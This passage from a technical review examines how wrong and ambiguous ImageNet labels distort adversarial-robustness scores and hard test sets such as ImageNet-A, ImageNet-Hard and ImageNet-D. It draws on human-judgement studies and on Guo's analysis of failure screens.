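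A regular classifier is not necessarily a good one. Kamberov's formula gives seven ways to divide four unconnected groups of pictures between two labels. All seven are regular, including divisions unrelated to what the class names mean.

The argument also depends on which inputs count as possible. If every arrangement of pixels counts, a long series of imperceptible steps can probably turn any picture into any other. Then even "school bus" and "broccoli" have no regular classifier, and the result is not specific to "laptop" and "notebook". If only the photographs in a test set count, few will have a Doppelgänger, and the problem may be well defined despite the overlapping names. Being unsure which name fits a picture is different from being unable to tell two pictures apart. The open and closed laptop are easy to tell apart, so Kamberov's theorem does not apply directly to that pair.

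The theorem proves that adversarial Doppelgängers exist, but not how common they are. Kamberov shows that the share of inputs on which such an attack succeeds cannot exceed the share that have an adversarial Doppelgänger. If weights are spread evenly from 100 to 200 grams and the classifier switches labels at 145 grams, about 5.7% of the weights have one. Calculating an equivalent figure for ImageNet would require measuring which photographs people can tell apart.

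Kamberov also shows that, in well-defined problems, once a classifier is accurate enough, all its remaining mistakes are adversarial Doppelgängers, so making it more robust to them means making it more accurate. For natural images, the accuracy required could be extremely high. If a class makes up a thousandth of all pictures and the Doppelgängers of one of its pictures make up a billionth, the proof applies only if the classifier recognises more than 99.9999% of each class.

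### Labels on the leaderboard and in recent attack papers

RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard uses the original labels, and its software reads the standard validation set. Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 validation images at random, used the same images for every entry, and let attacks change each pixel value by at most 4/255. In their formulas, they define y as the "correct label", and they assume that it stays correct after any permitted change.

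If the sample is typical of the validation set, Volkov and colleagues' annotators rejected the original labels of about 600 of the 5,000 images, and about 1,670 images have several acceptable labels. Leading classifiers differ by far fewer images. Xie and colleagues report AutoAttack results for ImageNet classifiers from the leaderboard, and the four highest scores are 58.31%, 57.26%, 56.42% and 55.86%. On 5,000 images, the gap between the last two would be 28 images.

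The order may still be right, since accepting more answers may raise all the scores by similar amounts, as it did in Shankar and colleagues' study of ordinary accuracy. Doubtful labels are more of a problem when comparing attacks. Xie and colleagues' attack lowered the robust accuracy of the ImageNet classifiers by only 0.04 to 0.22 points more than the best earlier single attack. A gain that small could come from finding more real mistakes or from reaching a neighbouring acceptable class more often, and the standard score does not distinguish between the two.

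Xie and colleagues ran a second test on a million web pictures without class labels, using the classifier's own answer on the clean picture in place of the label. They call the result relative robustness, which corresponds to the prediction-change definition. For the top five ImageNet classifiers on the leaderboard, it fell from above 59% on ImageNet to below 19% on the new pictures. The measure avoids wrong stored labels, but it also penalizes changes from one acceptable answer to another, or from a wrong answer to a right one. Web pictures may also show nothing from any ImageNet class, in which case there is no right answer to preserve. The drop shows that answers change far more often on the new pictures, but not how many of the changes are mistakes.

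Work from 2025 includes two other approaches: Fazlija and colleagues' single-label condition, and Kamberov's comparison of answers, which needs no stored label.

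## Experiments that check attacked images by other means than the label

A success rate based on original labels does not show how many of an attack's successes are real mistakes. To find out, researchers have asked people about attacked images and traced which classes the classifiers' answers moved to. Much of this work predates 2025 and used classifiers that newer ones have overtaken, so its percentages may not apply to current classifiers.

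### Asking people whether the new answer fits

Stock and Cissé (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, attacked ResNet-101, a supervised classifier, on images from 20 ImageNet classes. They altered only images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Five crowd workers then saw each altered image with the classifier's new answer and said whether that class was relevant to the picture. The error rate on the attacked images was 92.04% by the original labels and 76.78% when Stock and Cissé also accepted the answers that workers had found relevant.

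About one in six of the recorded errors was therefore an answer that people would accept, so most of the attack's successes were still real errors. That share may be too high, because people tend to agree when asked a yes-or-no question, and an answer can be "relevant" without being "correct". Asking the same question about randomly chosen classes would show how much agreement comes from the wording alone. On the other hand, the attack might have caused more real errors if it had been rerun to avoid the acceptable answers too.

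Whether people accept an answer also depends on how much of the picture they see. In a second version of the task, workers saw only the regions that LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's output, had identified as contributing most to the new answer. For some images, most workers who saw the whole picture rejected the answer, but those who saw only these regions accepted it. One attacked picture of a jeep, for example, received the answer "ambulance". Stock and Cissé attribute such cases to the attack shifting the classifier's attention to details that support the new answer, such as a red cross.

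How the question was asked also mattered in a later dispute. For *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose among labels for images that had fooled a classifier, and found that their choices tended to match the classifier's. They used images with visible patterns, and doubted that anyone would see a gibbon in the faintly altered panda. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-examined the results and found much less agreement than Zhou and Firestone had reported. A person who recognises nothing in a picture still has to choose a label, and the least unlikely one may be the classifier's answer.

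A middle option reduces this pressure. The annotators for *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of generated pictures with added snow or a cartoon style, could answer "class", "partly class" or "not class". With those options, a worker could have marked the jeep as partly an ambulance.

Nobody seems to have repeated Stock and Cissé's experiment on a classifier from 2025 or 2026. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) comes closest, but it uses the stored ReaL labels instead of new judges, and it perturbs its images in various ways rather than attacking them as Stock and Cissé did. Of its 500 test images, 473 have at least one ReaL label, and for 49 of those the ReaL labels don't include the original label. Rescoring with the ReaL labels changed 10% to 19% of the individual records in two of the study's outcome categories.

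### Where the answers land

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Pintor and colleagues studied attacked images without human judges. They took the 19,025 validation images that seven networks all labelled correctly, altered them to fool one network, and kept the altered images that also fooled another. This gave 289,244 transferred adversarial examples, or about 15 per original image. For 71.1% of them, the new prediction was among the five classes that had ranked highest for the clean image, and for 59.6% it was among the top three.

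They also used the WordNet hierarchy to check whether the new answer belonged to the same group of animals as the original label. The last column below shows the result we would expect if the new answers were spread evenly over the other 999 classes.

| Group | Classes in group | New answer in the same group | If spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
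| Primates | 20 | 56.8% | 1.9% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |

The canine figure is high partly because that group has many classes, most of them dog breeds. But the feline group has only 13 classes, and more than half of its attacked images were still classified as another feline. Attacks evidently tend to push an image across the nearest class boundary rather than into a random class.

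Dogs are also overrepresented, making up 13% of the source photographs but 18% of the adversarial examples, because each dog picture produced about 21 adversarial examples, compared with 12 for each bird picture. The benchmark has 120 dog breeds, which give an untargeted attack many easy ways to succeed.

One of the two attacks could change each pixel value by up to 38/255, about 15% of the full range and more than nine times the 4/255 that RobustBench allows on ImageNet. Ozbulak and colleagues chose this limit to obtain many examples that transferred. Changes that large are often visible and could make a breed harder for people to recognise too. The seven networks included AlexNet, a weak classifier by later standards, so the images that all seven classified correctly were probably clearer than average. A smaller share of them would then have several acceptable labels than in the full validation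 set.

### Whether another dog breed is a harmless answer

Ozbulak and colleagues call many of these answers plausible misclassifications. They ask whether confusing two brown dog breeds should count as much as misreading a road sign and causing an accident. Their comparison also shows a problem with grouping classes by meaning, since two road signs belong to the same group but mistaking one for the other may cause the accident. For this reason, *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), which studies attacks that use misleading text, counts every misclassification as a success.

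If the test is whether a careful annotator would accept the answer, an attack that changes "beagle" to "husky" has usually caused an error, because dog breeds don't overlap the way notebook computers and laptops do. The exception is an image whose original breed label was wrong, since the attack could then change the answer to the true breed.

A classifier that labels a beagle "husky" is wrong whatever it is used for, but how much the error matters depends on the use. The error does no harm in software that only has to detect animals on a road, whereas it makes a service for finding lost dogs fail.

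Similarity in meaning also does not fully predict which classes a classifier confuses. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) examined GoogLeNet, an older network, on 800 pictures from 117 dog classes. Under attack, the network switched to classes with visual patterns similar to those in the original pictures. Occasionally such a pattern led it to a class with a very different meaning.

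### Counting only unrelated answers

In *The Importance of Image Interpretation*, Zhao, Dang and Larson (2022) proposed counting an attack as successful only if the new answer is unrelated in meaning to the original label. They call this a semantic mismatch, whereas the usual score requires only a label mismatch. For a picture of a mug, the answer "turnip" would count as a success but "cup" would not. This criterion also allows testing of commercial services that use their own unpublished lists of classes, where an exact match with an ImageNet label may be impossible.

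One experiment tested attacks on two Google Cloud Vision services, one that locates objects and one that lists labels for the whole picture. It used four ImageNet classifiers to alter 400 images, changing pixel values by up to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale so that each image would be recognized as a randomly assigned class. A single judge then read up to ten answers for each image. An untargeted success meant that none of the answers was related to the original label, and a targeted success meant that at least one was related to the assigned class. The table gives the results for the strongest of three attacks.

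| Service | Unaltered images, untargeted "success" | Attacked images, untargeted | Attacked images, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 31.50% | 62.50% | 19.25% |
| Label detection | 9.75% | 35.00% | 6.25% |

Such a test needs the clean images as a control, because object detection gave no related answer for 126 of the 400 images before anyone had altered them (first column). It returned fewer than three answers per image on average, compared with almost ten for label detection, so it had fewer chances to name something relevant. Some of the failures could also come from wrong original labels, since the judge compared the answers with those labels.

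Even so, the attack raised the number of object-detection failures from 126 to 250. It ruined the answers for at least 124 of the 274 images that had not failed initially, or 45%. This minimum assumes that all 126 initial failures remained failures. The same calculation for label detection gives at least 101 of 361 images, or 28%.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as related. Zhao and colleagues accepted answers from the original label's broader category, so "dog" was acceptable for a basenji. But they describe someone who wants to share bedroom photographs without revealing that they show the inside of a house. For that person, an attack that changes "bedroom" to "living room" has failed, even though the answer is wrong. The answers for a picture labelled "espresso" included "tableware", which is unrelated to coffee but describes the cup. Zhao and colleagues recommend using more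 judges and measuring how well they agree.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, instead use a taxonomy of labels to separate near misses from real errors when they evaluate images generated from written instructions. This makes the rule consistent, but any fixed taxonomy has to draw that line at the same level for every use. Counting only semantic mismatches as attack successes can miss wrong answers, whereas counting every label mismatch can include right ones.

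### Whether the altered picture still shows its class

An attack can also make a correct label wrong by changing what the picture shows. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens on CIFAR-10 when AutoAttack may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. They used adversarial training, in which a classifier learns to give the right answer on images that are attacked during training. Their best classifier had 73.71% robust accuracy, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first for CIFAR-10.

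That left 2,629 successful attacks on the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 sorted the attacked images into the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The team called an image valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid, meaning that they no longer showed their original class. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the classifier, because the picture now looked like something else. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

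The three people made mistakes on somewhat more images than the rule excludes. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy at 90.46%, assuming that the three would have recognised all 7,371 images that the classifier still got right under attack. The claim that about 10% of attacked images are invalid comes from this estimate. The attack was largely responsible for the mistakes, since the same people did much better on the clean versions, which they saw afterwards. The estimate matches the team's projection that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much developers scale up training, but it is based on three judges, all from the team that made the projection.

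The figure can't be assumed to hold for ImageNet, because CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide and the limit was twice the one on the ImageNet leaderboard. The figure also depends on the classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. A weaker classifier might have changed its answers long before the pictures changed for a human viewer.

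Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports a similar effect with the same limit on CIFAR-100, a related set with 100 classes. A lecture audience identified an attacked picture of a house as a road, and one of the sea as a mountain, just as the classifier had. The test involved two pictures and a short list of possible answers, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. Fort had also helped develop the defence under attack.

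His note also documents a programming error in an earlier attack on that defence. The code added each round of changes to the previous round's result, so the total change could reach 160/255 instead of staying within the limit of 8/255. In Fort's preliminary test within that limit, the defence had over 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports 14%, compared with the 48% first claimed.

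#### What the SCOOTER ratings measured

Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 people to judge images from six unrestricted attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Each person rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). To avoid ambiguous labels, they selected 2,966 validation images that the classifier labelled correctly with high confidence and which showed exactly one ImageNet object according to ReaL.

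| What the attack changes | Attack success rate | Mean rating, altered images | Mean rating, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation of the whole picture | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| Colours, using hints for a colouring program | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Colours of separate regions | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| Image generator's compressed version, guided by its attention maps | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
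| Picture sampled to fool the classifier yet stay near the original | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| Image generator's compressed version, along a learned surface | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible if the average ratings of real and altered images differed by no more than 0.2 points. All six attacks exceeded this limit by a wide margin. The attack that fooled the classifier most often was also the easiest to notice, and the least noticeable one seldom fooled the classifier.

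The participants judged whether a picture looked edited, so their ratings do not show whether its label still applies. A green dog could get a low rating because it looks edited, but it is still a dog. A convincing edit could get a high rating even if it replaced the object. This is a real possibility for the attack in the last row, whose results Fazlija and colleagues describe as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. Their definition of an adversarial example requires people to give the altered image the same label as before, which the ratings do not test.

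### Mistakes that no label dispute explains

The CIFAR-10 experiment separates measurement error from real weakness most directly. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images, their classifier's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49% and their estimate of human accuracy rose to 96.46%, leaving a gap of about 17 points. People could still recognise the other 1,902 images that had fooled the classifier, which made up 72% of its failures.

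Another test avoided doubtful labels by using ten ImageNet classes that look very different from one another. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covered pictures with geometric masks and had people and classifiers choose among only those ten classes. People were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty. Many of the classifiers became much less accurate, starting at the easiest level, though a ResNet-50 with adversarial fine-tuning stayed far more accurate. The human figure is rough because there were only 25 pictures per level, but confusion between similar classes cannot explain the gap between people and classifiers.

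Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, did without original labels altogether. They used an image generator to make pictures on which two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers disagreed. Let f and g be the two classifiers, and let f(A | x) be the probability that f gives to class A for picture x. The search adjusted the generator's input to make

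−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

as small as possible, which happens when f is sure of A and g is sure of B. The classes came from a list of eight that nobody would treat as equivalent, including "lion", "race car" and "container ship". Using every pairing of four classifiers, Reznik and colleagues produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each picture by choosing between its two classes.

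Each classifier agreed with individual people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to split it from another classifier. The average had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers give opposite answers to each picture, so exactly one of them agrees with any given person. The figures are therefore not evidence of guessing, but they do show that none of the four classifiers was clearly closer to human judgement than the others. People largely agreed with each other, and the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

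The stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench, which were not used to make the pictures. Their answers matched people's on 67.3% of judgements on average, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%. The 14-point difference cannot come from ImageNet's test labels, because the comparison does not use them. The difference does not show how often these classifiers fail on ordinary photographs, since the search was designed to find unusual pictures and the participants could not answer "neither".

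### Wrong labels in the training set

Wrong labels can also make a classifier genuinely easier to attack if they are in its training set. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, give a proof and several experiments. In a simple version of the proof, all pictures fall into k equally common clusters. Each cluster has radius ρ and contains a single class. A share η of the training labels is wrong at random. If the number of training examples m satisfies

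m ≥ (k ÷ η) × ln(k ÷ δ),

then every cluster contains at least one mislabelled example with probability 1 − δ or more. With 100 clusters, 5% wrong labels and δ = 5%, about 15,200 training examples are enough.

Suppose the classifier has learned to reproduce every training label, including the wrong ones. Any two pictures in the same cluster are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker who may change a picture by that much can turn it into a mislabelled example in its cluster and get the wrong answer. The classifier may still be almost perfect on unaltered pictures, because few of them lie right next to such an example.

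Sanyal and colleagues tested this with two images of handwritten digits, a 0 and a 1, from the MNIST collection. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to them, then swapped some of the labels. When the examples varied enough for a network to memorise the wrong labels, its ordinary test error stayed close to zero over a range of label error rates while its error under attack jumped. The attacked images also clustered around mislabelled examples in the network's internal representation, as the proof suggests. On the full MNIST set, error under attack again rose much faster than ordinary error.

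Adversarial training partly prevents this memorisation. After the team gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or about 9,000, an ordinary network fitted every label. An adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 labels, 994 of them random, so it must still have fitted most of the random labels. Adversarial training also tends to stop a network from learning rare images with correct labels, because it cannot distinguish a rare kind of dog from a mislabelled cat.

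Coarse labels, like wrong ones, can make a classifier more vulnerable. In another of the team's experiments, a network trained on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100 resisted attacks on the broader categories better than one trained only on those categories. Learning fine distinctions can therefore make a classifier more robust if evaluators count only the broad category, even though such distinctions give an attack on ImageNet more ways to be counted as a success.

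The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) accepts the link between memorised label errors and vulnerability, but newer experiments show that this link depends on the training method. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), researchers gave random labels to the hardest-to-learn training examples and then used adversarial training. Ordinary accuracy fell but robust accuracy hardly changed, which is consistent with the earlier finding that adversarial training leaves some difficult examples unlearned.

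The closest recent test on ImageNet is in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Training a vision transformer with a penalty for memorisation made it more accurate under three attacks and under random noise. The penalty discourages memorising correctly labelled examples as well as mislabelled ones, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of label errors.

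ImageNet's label errors also differ from the random ones in the proof. A classifier can learn to call pet ferrets "black-footed ferret" as a general rule, without memorising isolated exceptions. Such consistent errors probably do less to create weak spots than scattered ones, such as a terrier with the wrong breed name among hundreds of correctly labelled terriers. Measuring the effect would require training the same classifier once on the original labels and once on corrected ones, then attacking both and judging the results against the same set of acceptable answers.

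## Test sets made of images that models get wrong

Researchers also test classifiers on difficult images without using adversarial attacks. A common way to build such a test set is to collect many images and keep only those that existing models get wrong. This filter is easy to apply and ensures that those models score badly on the test. But standard scoring counts a correct prediction as an error when the label is wrong, so the filter keeps mislabelled images as well as hard ones.

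### How researchers built three hard test sets

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs. They downloaded pictures from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and took the labels from what users had written. The team ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each picture and removed the picture if either one classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often any one confusion could occur, then picked by hand clear pictures that each showed a single class. The ResNet-50 filter reduced 81,413 dragonfly pictures to 8,925, of which they shortlisted 1,452 and selected 80.

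ImageNet-A uses only 200 of ImageNet's classes. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them so that confusing one with another would be a serious mistake, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle, and they avoided classes that tend to overlap. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored about 2% on the finished set. The team estimates that people would score about 90%.

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built the test set *ImageNet-Hard* as part of a study of zooming. They showed CLIP 324 differently framed crops of each candidate image and kept the image only if CLIP got every crop wrong. The candidates came from ImageNet, from copies of its photographs with added fog, noise and other damage, and from existing test sets that include sketches and unusual views of objects. Of the 13,925 images that remained, the team removed 295 that were obviously unusable, some of them completely black. One author then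 flagged 3,133 images with doubtful labels, and the team removed 2,280 of these after 41 students had reviewed them. The team also removed 370 images from four overlapping pairs of classes, which included "sunglass" and "sunglasses" but not "laptop" and "notebook". The final set has 10,980 images, and Taesiri and colleagues estimated that 14.7% of the labels were still noisy.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated the pictures in *ImageNet-D* with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. They combined objects with hundreds of backgrounds, textures and materials, as in "a backpack in the wheat field", and used the object named in the description as the label. A large CLIP model recognised about 94% to 96% of the generated pictures. The team kept only those that four models all got wrong, so any picture in which Stable Diffusion had not drawn the requested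 object was likely to be kept. Graduate students and then crowd workers checked the remaining pictures. The workers saw the name of the intended object and answered whether they could recognise it in the picture and whether the thing shown could be used as that object. The final set has 4,835 images from 113 classes, and the reported agreement was 91.09%.

### Why repeated failure is weak evidence of difficulty

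Zhang and colleagues tested whether the images that their filter models got wrong would also challenge other models. As they raised the number of filter models from one to eight, the accuracy of three other models on the remaining images fell. They took this as a sign that the images were difficult in general, but wrong labels would produce the same pattern. If a picture of a spatula has the label "ladle", every model that recognises the spatula counts as wrong, and adding more capable models makes the failure more consistent.

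This was a known problem for ImageNet. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) compares the images that no model classifies correctly with a list of suspected label errors. Guo (2026) writes in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that such images are disproportionately likely to be mislabelled or impossible to classify. It remained unclear how the share of wrong labels depends on how the images are selected.

### Screening the relabelled validation set

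Guo measured this on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which annotators have relabelled twice, for ReaL and for ReImageNet. He ran 103 public classifiers on the images, of which 67 were supervised, 22 were zero-shot, and 14 had first trained on other, often much larger, image collections and then received an ImageNet output layer. He could then apply any failure screen to the images and count how many of those it kept had wrong labels. He counted a label as wrong if the annotators had marked neither that class nor an equivalent one in the image.

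Guo used ReImageNet as the main reference and set aside the 2% of images on which its annotators were unsure. Of the remaining 48,912 images, 11.1% have a wrong label. Keeping only the images that a single ResNet-50 got wrong left about a quarter of them, and 28% of those had a wrong label. Keeping only the images that all 66 supervised classifiers in the main analysis got wrong left 1,892, of which 1,833 had a clear annotation. Of these 1,833, 61% had a wrong label.

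Another 26% were correctly labelled but showed several labelled objects. For 71% of the surviving images, at least one model had named a class that was in the picture. Only 11%, or 204 images, were what a hard test needs, because they had a correct label and a single object and every model still got them wrong.

According to the ReaL relabelling, 15.7% of all images have wrong labels, compared with 69% of the images that all 66 classifiers get wrong. The share also rises under the other relabelling, although the two disagree about whether the label is right for 14% of the images.

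### The arithmetic of a failure screen

Guo relates four quantities:

- π is the share of all images that have a wrong label.
- c is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive the screen.
- f is the share of all images that survive.
- θ is the share of survivors that have a wrong label.

In a set of N images, πN have a wrong label, and cπN of those survive. The total number of survivors is fN. Dividing the first number of survivors by the second gives

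θ = cπN ÷ fN = πc ÷ f.

The error rate rises when c is greater than f, meaning that wrongly labelled images survive more often than images in general. For the strictest screen, f is 1,833 ÷ 48,912, or 3.75%. About 1,118 of the whole set's roughly 5,410 wrongly labelled images survive, so c is 20.7%. The formula gives 11.1% × 20.7% ÷ 3.75%, or about 61%.

The same calculation for one ResNet-50 shows what happens as the screen becomes stricter:

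| Screen | Survivors | Wrong labels that survive | Right labels that survive | Survivors with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48,912 | 100% | 100% | 11.1% |
| One ResNet-50 fails | 11,518 | 59% | 19% | 27.6% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 1,833 | 21% | 1.6% | 61% |

Screening with 66 classifiers instead of one removes about 65% of the wrongly labelled images that a single classifier would leave in, and 91% of the correctly labelled ones. The stricter screen therefore leaves fewer wrongly labelled images, but they make up a larger share of the images that remain.

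The strictest screen leaves out almost four fifths of the wrong labels because at least one of the 66 classifiers predicted the same wrong label. Classifiers that have learned ImageNet's consistent labelling mistakes, such as labelling pet ferrets "black-footed ferret", would often do this. A screen made of supervised classifiers is therefore probably better at finding isolated mistakes than consistent ones.

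Strict screens work much like tools for finding label errors. When Guo took the same number of images by choosing those whose labels the 66 classifiers gave the lowest probability, 58% had wrong labels. The two selections shared 77% of their images. The builder of a hard test set keeps such images, which a team cleaning a dataset would send back to annotators.

### Predicting the error rate of a new screen

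Across hundreds of screens, c fell steadily with f, though more slowly. Guo described this with a power law, c = eᵃ × f^β, in which a and β are constants fitted to the data. Substituting it into the earlier formula gives the predicted share of wrong labels among the survivors:

θ = π × eᵃ × f^(β − 1).

Because β is less than 1, θ rises as f falls. Each time the number of surviving images halves, the share of wrong labels is multiplied by 1.34 if the screen uses more models, by 1.49 if one model has to fail on more random crops, and by only 1.24 for zooming. Given 324 crops of each image, ResNet-50 gave the stored label at least once for 90% of the correctly labelled images it had first missed, but also for 78% of the wrongly labelled ones. The second figure may be high because some crops happen to frame something that resembles the wrong class.

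Guo fitted the constants using only supervised classifiers, then tested the curve on screens made with the other two groups of classifiers. Its average error was 2.4 percentage points for each group. This is good evidence that the curve does not depend on the particular classifiers, but all of these screens used the same photographs.

He also replayed the rules behind the three hard test sets on the validation images:

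| Rule | Images that survive | Wrong labels, measured | Wrong labels, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D: four models fail | 10.8% | 41.4% | 41.5% |
| ImageNet-Hard: CLIP fails on all 324 crops | 3.3% | 53.6% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-A: ResNet-50 fails on ten crops, 200 classes | 2.3% | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| The ImageNet-A rule with all 1,000 classes | 6.9% | 28% | about 32% |

For ImageNet-D's rule, the fitted constants are a = 0.389 and β = 0.581, and f is 0.108. Multiplying 11.1% by e^0.389 and by 0.108^(−0.419) gives the prediction of about 41.5%.

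Zhang and colleagues also applied their screen to ordinary ImageNet photographs. A CLIP model that was not used in the screen scored 11.1% on the photographs that passed, compared with 21.9% on ImageNet-D. They concluded that generated images can expose the failures of new models about as well as natural ones. But the ImageNet-D replay indicates that about 41% of the photographs that passed have wrong labels, so much of the low score on them may be due to label errors rather than difficulty.

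#### The effect of a shorter list of classes

The prediction for ImageNet-A's rule fails because the rule limits the classifier to 200 classes. A classifier that would have confused a picture with one of the other 800 may choose the stored label instead. Fewer images then pass the screen, which makes it look stricter.

Shortening the list of possible answers from 1,000 to 200, however, removes correctly and wrongly labelled images at similar rates. The replay used the 9,766 validation images from these classes that had clear annotations, 6.5% of which are wrongly labelled. With 1,000 possible answers, about 190 wrongly labelled and 486 correctly labelled images survived the screen. With 200, about 54 and 169 did. The shorter list therefore removed 72% of the wrongly labelled survivors and 65% of the correctly labelled ones, so the error rate hardly changed. According to the curve, a screen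 with so few survivors should have removed correctly labelled images at a much higher rate than wrongly labelled ones, as happens when more models or more crops are added.

#### New collections of images

The curve was less accurate on new collections. Its predictions were off by an average of 10.1 points over all the CIFAR-10 screens, and it usually predicted too few wrong labels for the strict ones. Only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's test labels differ from the class that most people choose, but the strictest screens built from the best classifiers let through 13 to 36 images, about half of them mislabelled. Guo suggests that these classifiers get so few correctly labelled images wrong that mislabelled ones make up much of what passes the screen.

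On ImageNet-V2, he used the relabelling by Anzaku and colleagues as the reference. For the mildest screen, the measured and predicted shares of wrong labels were both 27%. For images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, the measured share was 67%, but the curve predicted 46%. When two AI models judged the labels instead, the estimate for the same images was 53% and the prediction was 58%. The curve's error therefore depends on whose judgement is treated as correct. In either case, more than half of these images appear to be mislabelled.

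### Wrong labels in the released sets

The replays show how the rules affect ImageNet's validation images. The results are not estimates for the published test sets, which used other images that people checked further.

#### ImageNet-Hard

About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet, so those images can be checked against ReImageNet's annotations. Guo matched 5,646 of them to their originals by comparing small thumbnails, and 5,464 had a clear annotation. For 32% of those, the annotators found none of the objects that ImageNet-Hard accepts as answers. That is more than twice the 14.7% that Taesiri and colleagues estimated for the whole set, although they did not describe how they inspected the images.

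Guo classed 4,551 of the matched images as unchanged copies and the rest as damaged versions. The count of unchanged copies looks too high, because in his own replay CLIP misclassified all 324 crops for only 3.3% of the unaltered validation images, or about 1,650. Most of the "unchanged" images are therefore probably lightly damaged copies that look the same as the original in a thumbnail. If so, ImageNet-Hard may contain several differently damaged copies of the same mislabelled photograph, and the 32% is a share of test images, not of separate photographs.

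Nobody has independently relabelled the other half of the set, but a volunteer annotator looked at 200 of its images without seeing any model's answer. The annotator could decide on 143 and judged 41% of those labels wrong. The rate was 34% for sketches and 66% for ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed from unusual viewpoints. The ObjectNet figure comes from only 32 images, and the photographers knew what they were photographing, so some labels judged wrong may be correct even if nobody could recognise the object from the picture. Combining the two halves, Guo estimates that 36% of ImageNet-Hard's labels are wrong, or 44% after allowing for errors the annotator probably missed.

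#### ImageNet-A

The same annotator judged 200 images from ImageNet-A and could decide on 140 of them. Of those 140, 10% had a wrong label, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 16%. This is no higher than the 11.1% for ImageNet as a whole. The 6.5% for ImageNet's own images in the same 200 classes is a closer comparison, and it also lies within the interval. The rate among all 200 images could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how many of the 60 unclear ones are mislabelled.

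Hand selection probably explains much of the difference between the two sets. Hendrycks and colleagues chose only 80 of the 1,452 dragonfly pictures on their shortlist, so they could easily leave out doubtful ones. Taesiri and colleagues instead kept every image unless someone had a reason to remove it.

AdVQA, a test set of questions about pictures, offers some support for this explanation. It consists of questions that had fooled a model, but people also checked that each one was answerable. Its answers were disputed less often than those in VQA v2, an ordinary set of such questions (10.5% compared with 19.2%), although Guo had expected them to be disputed more often. The two sets also differ in their pictures and in how people wrote the questions, so the checking may not be the whole reason.

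No comparable audit exists for the released ImageNet-D. Its crowd workers may have approved doubtful labels, as ImageNet's original workers did.

#### How reliable the annotator was

The images the annotator checked included 30 validation images on which ReaL and ReImageNet agreed. The annotator missed 4 of the 14 wrong labels that could be decided and rejected no correct ones. The audit rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, but 30 images checked by one person are a weak basis for correcting them.

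### How well AI models judge labels

Guo also used two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to check larger samples. Guo gave each model an image with several possible classes and their definitions, and counted the image as mislabelled only if both models rejected its label. In the table, precision is the share of labels rejected by both models that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that they both rejected.

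| Images | Reference | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random validation images | ReImageNet | 68% | 47% |
| Validation images that passed strict screens | ReImageNet | 86% | 68% |
| ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard | ReImageNet | 76% | 40% |
| Other images in ImageNet-Hard | one annotator | 84% | 65% |
| ImageNet-A | one annotator | 33% | 7% |

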